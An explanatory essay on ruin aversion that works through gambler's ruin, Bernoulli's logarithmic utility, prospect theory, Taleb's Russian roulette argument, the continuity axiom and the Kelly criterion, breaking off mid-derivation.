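# Ruin aversion: why people refuse favourable bets that could cost them everything

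## Expected value, utility and ruin: the ideas needed to judge the cases

Ruin aversion is the refusal of gambles that could take all of a person's resources, or their life, even when the gamble pays well on average. Actuaries, economists, psychologists and biologists have all studied versions of it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes books on risk, argues that the refusal is rational, and that much of what economists call risk aversion and loss aversion is really people avoiding ruin. Other researchers explain the same choices with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, or with prospect theory, its main psychological rival. Judging between these accounts requires a little probability and two formulas.

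### Expected value and the absorbing barrier

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails has an expected value of half of $150 minus half of $100, which is $25. A gamble with an expected value above zero is favourable. Someone who takes this toss thousands of times, with enough money to cover the losing streaks, will almost certainly gain close to $25 a toss on average.

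Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, such as death, bankruptcy or extinction. Mathematicians model it as an absorbing barrier, a level at which a process stops for good. In the classic case, a gambler starts with i dollars and bets $1 at a time, winning each bet with probability p and losing it with probability q = 1 − p. Play stops when the gambler reaches a target of N dollars or has nothing left.

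Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the odds by looking one bet ahead. After a single bet the gambler holds either i + 1 or i − 1 dollars, so the chance of success from i is p times the chance from i + 1 plus q times the chance from i − 1. It follows that each extra dollar in hand raises the chance of success by q/p times as much as the dollar before it did. Adding up these steps from 0 to N gives the answer:

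- Even game (p = q): chance of ruin = 1 − i/N
- Uneven game: chance of ruin = 1 − [1 − (q/p)^i] / [1 − (q/p)^N]

A small edge can greatly change the chance of ruin. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* sets an exercise about a woman who brings $40 to an American roulette table and bets $1 on red until she has $50 or nothing. If each bet were a fair coin toss, her chance of going broke would be 20 per cent. But only 18 of the wheel's 38 slots are red, so she wins about 47 per cent of her bets, and her chance of going broke is about 65 per cent.

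If the gambler sets no target and plays for ever, ruin is certain unless the bets are better than fair, in which case the chance of ruin is (q/p)^i. At p = 0.6, a very good bet, a gambler who starts with $1 still goes broke two times out of three. The chance falls to 44 per cent with $2 and to under 2 per cent with $10. So a favourable bet gives little protection to someone who starts with very little money.

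In the last calculation, the danger shrinks as the fortune grows. But if a risk stays the same at every exposure, as in Russian roulette, and the exposures never stop, ruin eventually comes with probability 1. Taleb and his co-authors build on this point in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014).

### Bernoulli's logarithm

Expected value does not depend on who is betting. In a Latin paper published in 1738 and translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket worth either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both can be right because what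 matters to each man is the money's utility, meaning how much it is worth to him.

Bernoulli's hypothesis was that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so an extra ducat adds twice as much utility for someone with half the fortune. Adding up such gains makes utility proportional to the logarithm of wealth. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible final fortunes, weighted by probability, and a person should take the gamble if this exceeds the utility of their current wealth. When two fortunes are equally likely, the square root of their product is the certain fortune with the same expected utility. Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin. Each will end up with 50 or 150, and the square root of 50 × 150 is a little under 87, so the bet is equivalent to losing more than 13 ducats, even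 though it is fair. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet is equivalent to losing only about 6.

The same rule dealt with a puzzle posed by Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas, now called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each extra toss needed. The expected value is infinite, yet any sensible person would sell the chance to play for 20 ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

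Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any chance of ending with nothing makes expected utility minus infinity. Bernoulli calculated that, for an even chance of winning G, a person with fortune F should stake at most F × G / (F + G), which is always less than F. Whoever risks an entire fortune, he concluded, "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain." For money, then, the strongest claim about ruin is nearly three centuries old and came from expected utility theory.

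The conclusion that no prize justifies risking everything depends on the logarithm, though. Modern expected utility theory requires only some utility function over final wealth, usually one that flattens as wealth grows. That flattening produces risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested the square root of wealth instead, in a 1728 letter that Bernoulli quotes in his paper. The square root of zero is zero, which is finite, so with Cramer's function some prize is large enough to justify risking everything.

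### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky doubted that people think in terms of final wealth at all. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they asked one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month, and to choose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more. The sure thing was chosen by 84 per cent. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 per cent gambled. Counting the imagined gift, both groups chose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so a theory based only on final wealth cannot explain why their answers differed. The questions were hypothetical, a weakness that Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged.

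Their explanation was that people count gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. In Kahneman and Tversky's (1984) example, people see a $20 bet on a coin toss as a possible gain of $20 and a possible loss of $20. Hardly anyone sees it as a choice between current wealth and an even chance of that wealth plus or minus $20. The loss weighs more than the gain, which is called loss aversion.

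The version most researchers use comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The value of a gain of x is x^0.88, and the value of a loss of x is −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each extra dollar count for slightly less, in both directions, and the 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. Decision weights then take the place of probabilities. The weight on a probability p is

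w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. An even chance gets a weight of about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. A 1 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 per cent.

That last figure matters for ruin because someone who weights a 1 per cent chance at four times its actual probability will buy insurance against it, and an observer could easily mistake this for a special dread of catastrophe. In prospect theory, the overweighting applies as much to a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 as to a 1 per cent chance of losing a house. It is also unreliable for very small probabilities, which chances of ruin often are. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may greatly overweight such probabilities or neglect them altogether.

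All these numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were each paid $25 regardless of their choices and considered gambles of up to $400. The 2.25 in particular is not a fixed value. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) cites two recent meta-analyses in which the estimated coefficient depends on the range of gains and losses on offer, and an experiment in which the choice of gambles offered could weaken or even reverse loss aversion.

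### One pair of bets

Suppose a person owns $100,000 in all, and someone offers them an even chance to gain $150,000 or lose everything. The expected value is $25,000. Then someone offers them the same bet a thousand times smaller, with an even chance to gain $150 or lose $100 and an expected value of $25.

The large bet leaves the person with either $250,000 or nothing. Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of two fortunes is worth the square root of their product, which here is 0. Taking the bet is therefore as bad as owning nothing, and the person refuses. By Bernoulli's stake formula, the most this person should put up for an even chance of winning $150,000 is $60,000. The small bet leads to $100,150 or $99,900, and the square root of their product is $100,024.92. The person values this bet at $24.92, eight cents less than its expected value, and accepts. The difference is small because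 the logarithmic curve is almost a straight line over such a short stretch, as Bernoulli noted.

In prospect theory, the gain in the small bet has a value of 150^0.88, or about 82.2, which the weight of 0.42 reduces to 34.6. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.5, which the weight of 0.45 reduces to −58.8. The total is −24.2, so the person refuses. The large bet multiplies both amounts by 1,000. Because the value function is a power function, this multiplies both values by 1,000^0.88, or about 437, and the total becomes roughly −10,560. Scaling cannot change the sign of the total, so a person who refuses the small bet must refuse the large one too.

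The large bet fails only because $150 is too little to make up for a possible loss of $100, not because the bet risks ruin. With a gain of $300, the formula is positive, and it is then also positive for an even chance of gaining $300,000 or losing everything. The last column of the table gives the gain at which each theory switches.

| Theory | $150 against $100 | $150,000 against everything | Gain that would justify an even chance of losing everything |
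|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Accept | Accept | Above $100,000 |
| Square-root utility (Cramer) | Accept | Refuse | Above $300,000 |
| Logarithmic utility (Bernoulli) | Accept | Refuse | None |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | Refuse | Refuse | Above about $274,000 |

The prospect theory row deserves only limited weight. Tversky and Kahneman's finding that preferences scaled up roughly in proportion to the stakes justifies the power function, but they found this in gambles of no more than $400. Applying the result to someone's life savings is an extrapolation, and the 1979 paper had made an exception for intolerably large losses. The fit is rough even within the 1992 data. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202, well below the $274 that the parameters imply.

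The logarithmic row has its own weakness, because its result depends on what counts as losing everything. Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth. A beggar who takes in ten ducats a year, he wrote, would hardly accept fifty on condition that he never beg or work again, so even the beggar owns something, and only a person who is starving to death owns nothing. If the person with $100,000 also has a career worth another $200,000, the large bet leads to $450,000 or $200,000. The square root of the product is $300,000, so the person is exactly indifferent. With any more earning power than that, logarithmic utility favours the bet. Most people who lose their savings in mid-career are in this position, and it is hard to call them ruined. Logarithmic utility also permits bets that risk almost everything. For an even chance at $99.9 million, the formula allows a person with $100,000 and no earning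 power to stake $99,900 of it.

### Three aversions and three claims

Risk aversion, loss aversion and ruin aversion lead to different choices on these bets. Someone who is mildly risk averse will prefer a sure $25 to the small bet, but may well prefer the small bet to nothing. A loss-averse person turns the small bet down because losing $100 would hurt more than winning $150 would please. The Jason Collins blog's *Prospect theory* uses this toss to introduce loss aversion. Someone who is averse only to ruin has no reason to refuse the small bet, since losing would leave $99,900, but refuses the large one.

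But a person with logarithmic utility makes the same two choices, so they cannot show whether ruin aversion goes beyond ordinary expected utility. Ruin aversion in the strict sense means giving the chance of ruin more weight than the size of the loss alone would justify. Comparing losses on either side of a barrier can reveal it. If a shopkeeper with $100,000 must close for good once her funds fall below $20,000, ruin aversion predicts that her caution will jump when the possible loss exceeds $80,000, whereas logarithmic utility predicts only a smooth increase.

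Arguments about ruin often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that people avoid ruin. Researchers can test it by observing choices, if they can tell a ruinous loss from a merely large one.

The explanatory claim is that people are averse to risk and loss because they want to avoid ruin. Michael James on Money's *Does Loss Aversion Exist?* (2018) quotes Taleb as saying that people are simply "trying to avoid financial suicide." Taleb's *Opacity* also lists myopic loss aversion, the reluctance to invest that comes from checking results often and minding each loss, among supposed biases that are rational under a more realistic model of probability. The explanatory claim could be false even if the descriptive one is true, since a person may dread bankruptcy and still turn down a $100 coin toss for some unrelated reason.

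There is some theoretical support for explaining loss aversion as ruin avoidance. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality* studies an ordinary optimiser, with no built-in dislike of losses, in an environment that contains catastrophic states. The optimiser's best policy shows loss aversion and the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found, with caution over gains and risk seeking over losses. So ruin avoidance can produce this behaviour, but a model cannot show whether it does so in people.

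The normative claim is that refusing to risk ruin is rational whatever the gain. Econlib's *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, a review of Taleb's book *Skin in the Game*, quotes him as calling anything that hinders the survival of an individual or a group irrational. Hardly anyone disputes that ruin is very bad, but people disagree about whether a large enough gain could justify risking it. Under Bernoulli's utility function no prize is large enough, but under Cramer's a prize of $300,000 is. Experiments cannot determine which function a person ought to have.

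"Ruin aversion" has no agreed formal definition, and the candidate definitions give different answers in simple cases. *Behavioral Biases and Nonadditive Dynamics in Risk Taking* (2019) uses the term for a feature of its value function, which at one parameter setting gives risk seeking for losses of up to a fifth of a person's wealth and "a kind of ruin aversion" for larger ones. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2014) follows an actuarial tradition in which the investor tries to minimise the chance of running out of money before death, and cares about gains only as far as they help with that. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) sets the absorbing barrier above zero, so a person who hits it keeps a small sum. In that model the barrier alone is enough to make someone look risk averse. A bet that risks $30,000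 of a $100,000 fortune is ruinous on the 2019 function at the setting above, but whether it is ruinous in the barrier model depends on where the barrier is.

Loss aversion also has several definitions, but theorists have worked out how they are related. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) precisely characterises the weak and strong definitions, and *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) notes that strong loss aversion implies weak, but the reverse holds only under extra conditions. No comparable work relates the various meanings of ruin aversion, so anyone testing it must first state which losses count as ruin.

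## Russian roulette for a million dollars: Taleb's argument

Taleb's case against risking ruin rests on a story about Russian roulette. In *Fooled by Randomness* (2007, first published in 2001), he imagines a bored tycoon who offers $10 million to anyone willing to put a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers to their head and pull the trigger. He had a personal reason for choosing the example, having lost a comrade to the game during the Lebanese war, when they were in their teens.

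In the passage, which Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories* reprints at length, Taleb argues that people should judge a decision by all its possible outcomes, including those that didn't happen. Pulling the trigger has six equally likely outcomes, and the player gets rich in five and dies in one. Onlookers see only the outcome that happens, so the winner may become a role model to family and neighbours. Taleb therefore values $10 million won at Russian roulette differently from $10 million earned through dentistry, though both buy the same goods. He then imagines a 25-year-old who plays once a year. The chance of reaching 50 is about 1 per cent, but if thousands played, a few would survive and be extremely rich, alongside "a very large cemetery."

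In *Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb cut the prize to $1 million and used the Russian roulette story to criticise cost-benefit analysis. The player wins $1 million five times out of six, so the "expected" return is $833,333 a pull. By that measure the gamble is very favourable, but anyone who keeps playing eventually dies. The book concludes, as quoted by Michael James on Money, that "benefits never offset risks of ruin."

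### From the casino to the motorcycle

Taleb explains his argument most clearly in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a technical companion to his popular books. He begins with the absorbing barrier, a state that cannot be left once it is reached. A trader who goes bust cannot continue, so a strategy that will eventually go bust will lose all its past profits, however large they were.

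Because of the barrier, results for a crowd need not hold for one person. Suppose 100 people go to a casino. If the 28th goes broke, the 29th is unaffected, and the average over all 100 gives a good estimate of the casino's edge. But if one person goes day after day and goes broke on day 28, that player cannot play on day 29. Taleb calls the crowd's odds "ensemble probability" and the single player's odds "time probability", and he calls a situation ergodic if one can stand in for the other. He credits the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann with showing that economics textbooks confuse the two, an argument that Peters developed into a theory of time-average growth. The Swedish actuary Harald Cramér (not the Gabriel Cramer of the square root) had earlier dealt with a version of the problem, showing that insurance works only under a condition that excludes ruin from a single shock.

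Small risks also accumulate. Riding a motorcycle, smoking, flying one's own propeller plane and joining the mafia each carry a small risk of death, but Taleb writes that someone who does all four faces near-certain premature death. He would therefore judge a risk by how much it shortens life expectancy if the person keeps taking it at a given frequency. In his view, psychologists who present a gamble once and call people paranoid for overestimating small risks ignore this repetition. He concludes that risk aversion does not exist as a separate trait, and that what researchers observe is "a residual of ergodicity." People seem risk-averse when a theorist averages outcomes over a crowd, because each person has to live through their own gambles one after another.

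Taleb also offers evidence from survivors. He says Warren Buffett and Goldman Sachs want zero risk of ruin, not just a small one, which can explain how the bank had lasted 149 years. By the standard of his own roulette story, this is weak evidence, because it counts a bank that survived and leaves out the banks that thought the same way and failed. Taleb himself notes that Goldman Sachs needed a bailout.

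### How quickly small risks add up

If each exposure kills with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per exposure | After 1 | After 4 | After 25 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16.7% | 51.8% | 99.0% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.25% | 63.2% |
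| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.0025% | 1.0% |

A Russian roulette player is more likely than not to be dead after four pulls. A daily risk of only 1 in 10,000 kills 63 per cent of those who run it for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Taleb is plainly right that it is a mistake to round small risks down to zero.

Ruin is certain eventually if a constant risk is repeated forever, but not necessarily if the risk shrinks. Suppose the first exposure carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before. The risks add up to 2 per cent, and the total chance of ruin over an infinite number of exposures is just under that. But risks can shrink too slowly. If they run 1 in 2, 1 in 3, 1 in 4 and so on, the chance of surviving all the exposures up to the 1-in-n one is 1/n, which goes to zero. With independent risks that are each below 1, long-run survival is possible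 only if the risks have a finite sum. The gambler with a better-than-fair bet and no target can survive indefinitely because a $1 stake threatens a growing fortune less and less. So can a Russian roulette player who stops after pulling the trigger once.

Then there is the fact that everyone dies. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, run for 50 years, adds up to half of one per cent. Continued for ever it would reach certainty, but nobody continues for ever, and even the risk of dying in bed goes to probability 1 over time. Eventual certainty cannot tell a person which risks to refuse. (It has more force for something without a natural lifespan, such as a species, which is the concern of the precautionary principle.)

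Taleb's life-expectancy test avoids this difficulty because it measures how much a risk shortens life expectancy. A person with a 2 per cent chance of dying every year can expect to live about 50 more years. If riding a motorcycle adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year, life expectancy falls by 2.3 years, to about 47.7. One pull of the trigger shortens the 50 years by a sixth, or 8.3 years, and pulling it every year leaves about 5.5 years.

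These losses of life expectancy are useful to know, but they are finite, so they can be compared with gains. Some people will think a lifetime of motorcycling is worth losing 2.3 years of life, and nothing in the test shows that they are wrong. The test is therefore hard to reconcile with the statement that benefits never offset a risk of ruin. Life expectancy is also an ensemble average, taken over many people who each live once. It serves Taleb's purpose because it counts the years that death removes, so his objection applies better to averages that leave out the absorbing barrier than to all averages over a crowd.

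The accumulation of risks is a weaker argument against any one risk than it seems, because other dangers raise the total risk without making each new danger more harmful than it would be alone. When a person runs two independent risks, the combined chance of death is slightly less than the sum of the two, because a person can die only once. Riding a motorcycle shortens life expectancy by 2.3 years for someone who expects to live 50 more, but by about nine days for someone who expects only five more.

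### One pull is enough

No one has run the experiment, but nearly everyone would almost certainly refuse even one pull for $1 million. This is a problem for an argument based on repetition. With a single pull, a lone player and each member of a crowd face the same 1 in 6 chance of death, so the difference between ensemble and time does not explain the refusal.

The $833,333 figure is misleading because it counts death as a prize of $0, the same as winning nothing and walking home. A purely financial average is more informative if it covers repeated play and counts only the winnings of players who survive, divided among everyone who started. After n pulls, that average is n × (5/6)^n million dollars. It peaks at about $2 million after five or six pulls, falls to $262,000 by the 25th, and approaches zero as play continues. This average does show that endless play is worthless, but it still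 counts no loss from death itself, which is why it favours a second pull.

Expected utility theory deals with this by giving death a low but finite value. Call D the difference in utility between a person's life as it is and death, and call G the extra utility that the prize would bring to a living winner. Refusing leaves the person at D, while pulling the trigger gives a chance 1 − p of D + G and a chance p of zero. The person should accept if

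(1 − p) × G > p × D

With six chambers, the bet is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than a fifth of the person's remaining life. For most people $1 million is not worth that much, so they refuse, and they need no special rule about ruin to explain it. Suppose the money would add 5 per cent to the value of someone's life. That person should refuse any revolver with fewer than 21 chambers, be indifferent at 21, and accept with more.

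The condition also explains why a bigger prize may not help. Each extra dollar adds less utility as wealth grows, and if no sum of money could make a person's life 20 per cent better, no prize will persuade them to play with six chambers. The same person could still accept $1 million for a pull with a million chambers, so they need not regard death as infinitely bad. Taleb's position is that the number of chambers should make no difference, so for this person only very long odds can distinguish it from expected utility theory. Under that theory, it could also be rational for a parent with no other way to pay for a child's operation to play with six chambers.

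Prospect theory predicts a firmer refusal, as far as it applies. With the 1992 parameters, the 5 in 6 chance of winning gets a weight of 0.64 and the 1 in 6 chance of dying gets 0.23, so the value of the prize has to be at least 36 per cent as large as the harm of dying, compared with 20 per cent if the chances are unweighted. Smaller risks are overweighted even more, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss gets about 17 times its proper weight. Both calculations apply the formula far beyond the small stakes it was based on, and the theory's value function doesn't assign a value to death.

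Economists define risk aversion over amounts of money, and death is not an amount of money, so refusing to play Russian roulette is not risk aversion in their sense. A person with no aversion to financial risk would refuse too. Taleb is right that some caution is simply a wish to stay alive, and that economists who read it as a preference about money are mistaken. To show that risk aversion does not exist, he would have to explain the rest of people's caution in the same way, including their reluctance to take bets that could not ruin them, which the roulette example does not address.

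### Dying for ten dollars

Refusing ruin at any odds violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person acts as if maximising expected utility exactly when their preferences obey four axioms. They must be able to compare any two options, they must not prefer in circles, and they must ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. The fourth axiom, continuity, applies to any three outcomes where A is the worst, B is in the middle and C is the best. It requires some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which the person is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

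If someone prefers life with an extra $10 to life as it is, and life as it is to death, the continuity axiom implies that some risk of death is small enough for them to run for $10. Many people find this absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that they would probably still step into the road to pick up a dropped $10 note, although a car might hit them. Anyone who holds that benefits never offset a risk of ruin has to deny the axiom. Anyone who applies Bernoulli's logarithm to wealth all the way down to zero has to deny it for money too, because losing everything then has a utility of minus infinity, and no probability of ruin makes the gamble break even.

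The dropped bill is a thought experiment, but governments have had to estimate what risks people accept in practice. They use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade small changes in their risk of dying against money. The US health department's *Standard RIA Values 2025* (2025) draws its figures from a literature review of what individuals will pay to reduce their risk of death. People make such trades when they choose between a dangerous job and a safer one or decide whether a safer product is worth the price, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) names both kinds of decision as ones in which safety is a significant factor.

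The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures it updates for prices and real incomes. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The current value means that a typical person would give up about $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, not that anyone has agreed to die for $14.2 million. If 10,000 people each paid $1,420, the total would be $14.2 million, and they could expect one fewer death among them.

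This rate holds only for small risks, so it does not apply to the tycoon's revolver. If it did, a person would need about $2.4 million, a sixth of $14.2 million, and Taleb's $1 million would be too little while the original $10 million would be ample. As p rises, the gain a person needs, D × p / (1 − p), rises faster than p does, and each extra dollar adds less to G. The money needed can therefore grow much faster than the risk, and for a 1 in 6 chance of death there may be no sum that is enough.

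The evidence on small risks, though, suggests that people do not treat death as beyond price. It is less informative about whether they are right to accept those risks for money. Stefánsson points out in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* (2021) that someone who steps into the road for a banknote may not even think of the danger, and that the fact that people take such risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational.

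### A ladder down to catastrophe

Stefánsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University, therefore asks whether a person could consistently refuse to risk catastrophe for a slight improvement, however small the risk. He assumes the person cares about a quantity that comes in small steps, such as lifetime income. His argument also applies to length of life, since everyone dies and the only question is when.

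Most people would give up a certain date of death decades away for a gamble between dying one day later and one day earlier, if the odds of the later date were good enough. This is an easy case of continuity. It also seems reasonable to accept a bad result one day earlier still, if the odds of the good result improve to make up for it, since a single day makes little difference. Repeating this swap about 11,000 times moves the bad result 30 years earlier. Eventually the bad result is death today, and the person still finds the gamble as good as the original certainty. They have accepted a tiny chance of dying today in exchange for one extra day at the end of a long life.

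The proof relies on the swaps and on transitivity, which here means that two options each as good as a third are as good as each other. It does not need von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which requires people to ignore what two gambles have in common and which Stefánsson rejects. A person who refuses all risk of death today therefore has to reject one of the modest swaps. For that person, some day on the ladder must be so important that no improvement in the odds could make up for losing it.

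One way out is to draw a line between catastrophic outcomes and the rest, and to refuse all such swaps across it. For money, an absorbing barrier might supply the line. A shopkeeper who must close once her funds fall below $20,000 has a reason to treat $19,999 as very different from $20,000. A date of death has no such threshold. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggest instead, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), that continuity probably fails even in the easy cases, which would mean there is a step between two close outcomes that no odds could justify.

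Stefánsson also describes a compromise in which a person may run a small risk of catastrophe for a large gain but never for a trivial one. Such a person could refuse to risk death for $10 but accept the risk of surgery to cure years of pain. Stefánsson finds it "too extreme" to refuse every risk of catastrophe however great the possible improvement. His compromise keeps much of what is attractive in Taleb's position, but not its absolute ban on risking catastrophe.

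### The revolver with a hidden barrel

The first part of Taleb's two-part reply is that real choices are not isolated. Suppose a worker accepts $1,420, the going rate, for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and does so every working day. Each decision looks fair, but over 10,000 of them the worker has a 63 per cent chance of dying, and would earn the full $14.2 million only by surviving them all. Someone who considers each offer alone never weighs these totals. This is a sound criticism of deciding one offer at a time, and of experiments that present a single gamble and assume the subjects will see it as one. It does not refute expected utility theory, because the worker can apply the same acceptance condition to the whole career as one gamble, with p at 0.63, and will probably refuse.

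The other, much stronger part of the argument concerns the probabilities themselves. The chambers of a revolver are easy to count, but a passage of *Fooled by Randomness* quoted by The Pequod Review compares reality to a revolver with hundreds or thousands of chambers and a barrel that nobody can inspect. After a few dozen tries, people forget there is a bullet. Of those who pull the trigger 50 times on a revolver with 1,000 chambers, 95 per cent survive. With only 20 chambers, 8 per cent still survive, and they cannot tell from experience which revolver they had.

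Models may also misjudge rare risks. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that small calibration errors can change a model's estimate of a probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 50, citing the risks at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. At the official US value of a statistical life, a person should pay $14.20 to remove the smaller risk and $284,000 to remove the larger. They also mention a J.P. Morgan loss, announced as they were writing, that should have occurred once in ten billion years.

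Such errors do not cancel out. A calculated risk of 1 in a million can be too high by at most 1 in a million, but too low by almost any amount. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure of a model that gives a risk of 1 in a million, and thinks the risk is 1 in 50 if the model is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 5,000, 200 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Expected utility theory can accommodate this because it uses whatever probability a person holds after allowing for doubt. But the answer then depends on a guess about how often models fail, and the engineer's calculation hardly affects it.

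Taleb's practical advice is to limit the damage a rare event can do instead of trying to forecast it. He describes a firm that went bust in 2017 betting that markets would be calmer than expected, even though they were. To show how this can happen, he uses a contract that pays 1 − x² a day, where x is the size of that day's market move in standard deviations. A week with five moves of 1 and two quiet days earns 2. A week with six quiet days and one move of 5 has the same average move but loses 18. A better forecast of the average would not have saved the firm, but a limit on its losses would have, whatever the chance of a large move. This is good advice even for someone who thinks a big enough gain can justify a risk of ruin.

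How much to distrust a small probability depends on the data behind it. Road and workplace accidents kill thousands of people every year, so the average risk of crossing a street or taking a dangerous job is fairly well known. People run these risks for money, and distrust of small probabilities gives them little reason to stop. A new reactor design or a bet against market volatility has no such record, so a calculated risk of 1 in a million deserves very little trust.

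## A coin that adds 50 per cent or takes 40: growth over time against the average

Taleb's contrast between a crowd and a single player comes from two physicists, Peters and Gell-Mann, whose own example involves no deaths. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), they analyse a gamble in which a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent to the player's wealth, tails takes away 40 per cent, and the player stakes all the resulting wealth on the next toss.

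A player who starts with $100 has either $150 or $60 after the first toss, an average of $105. Each further toss raises the average by another 5 per cent, so after 100 tosses it is $100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150. A typical player ends with far less, because the most common result is 50 heads and 50 tails. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, in either order, so 50 such pairs leave $100 × 0.9^50, or about 52 cents. This is also the median result, and it amounts to a loss of about 5 per cent a toss, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

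More than half of the $13,150 comes from players who throw at least 71 heads, and only about 1 player in 62,000 does that. Jason Collins simulated 10,000 players for his blog and happened to get one of them. That player finished with $117 million, 70 per cent of all the money in the simulation. Meanwhile, 86 per cent of the players finished below their starting $100. When Collins extended the simulation to 1,000 tosses, the average fell to $24. The expected value after 1,000 tosses is a 24-digit number of dollars, but it depends on runs of luck too rare to expect among 10,000 players.

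Since each loss is a share of what remains, the player never reaches zero. The typical player has less than a cent after about 175 tosses, but a player with 52 cents could get back to $100 by throwing 13 heads in a row. That player's chance of ever getting back is at most about 7 per cent, whereas a player with nothing could never recover. The player's wealth therefore decays, but there is no absorbing barrier. A casino that turned away anyone with less than a dollar would create one, and more than half of the players would hit it within 90 tosses.

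Sharing can bring a player's typical growth closer to the 5 per cent average. If two players pool their money before every toss, each bet half of it on their own coin, and split the result, the typical loss shrinks from 5 per cent a toss to 0.2 per cent. With three players, it becomes a typical gain of 1.6 per cent. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that an average can matter to a member of a large group that shares resources, but they object that economists apply it to people who have nobody to share with.

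### Staking a quarter

A lone player can do something similar by holding money back. Suppose the player stakes a share f of wealth on each toss. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so one of each multiplies it by

(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²

The f term is the player's edge, and the squared term is the growth lost to ups and downs, which increases faster than the edge as the stake rises. The expression is highest where 0.1 = 0.4f, at f = 0.25. This is the Kelly fraction, named after John Kelly, who published his betting rule in 1956. Staking a quarter of wealth on each toss multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, so it typically grows by a factor of the square root of 1.0125, or 0.62 per cent a toss. At f = 0.5 the two terms cancel and the typical player's wealth stays the same. At higher stakes the typical player's wealth shrinks, although average wealth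 keeps rising with the stake.

| Share staked | Average growth per toss | Typical growth per toss | Average after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | $165 | $149 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | $1,181 | $100 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | $3,970 | $15 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 |

Some versions of the Kelly formula give 10 per cent for this coin instead of 25. Collins explains that they count only the money the player can lose, which is 40 per cent of the stake. In his simulation of the Kelly bet, 70 per cent of players were ahead after 100 tosses and 95 per cent after 1,000, when the median player had almost $50,000.

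Bernoulli would have given the same advice. Someone with logarithmic utility and wealth W values a stake of f at

½ ln[W(1 + 0.5f)] + ½ ln[W(1 − 0.4f)] = ln W + ½ ln[(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)]

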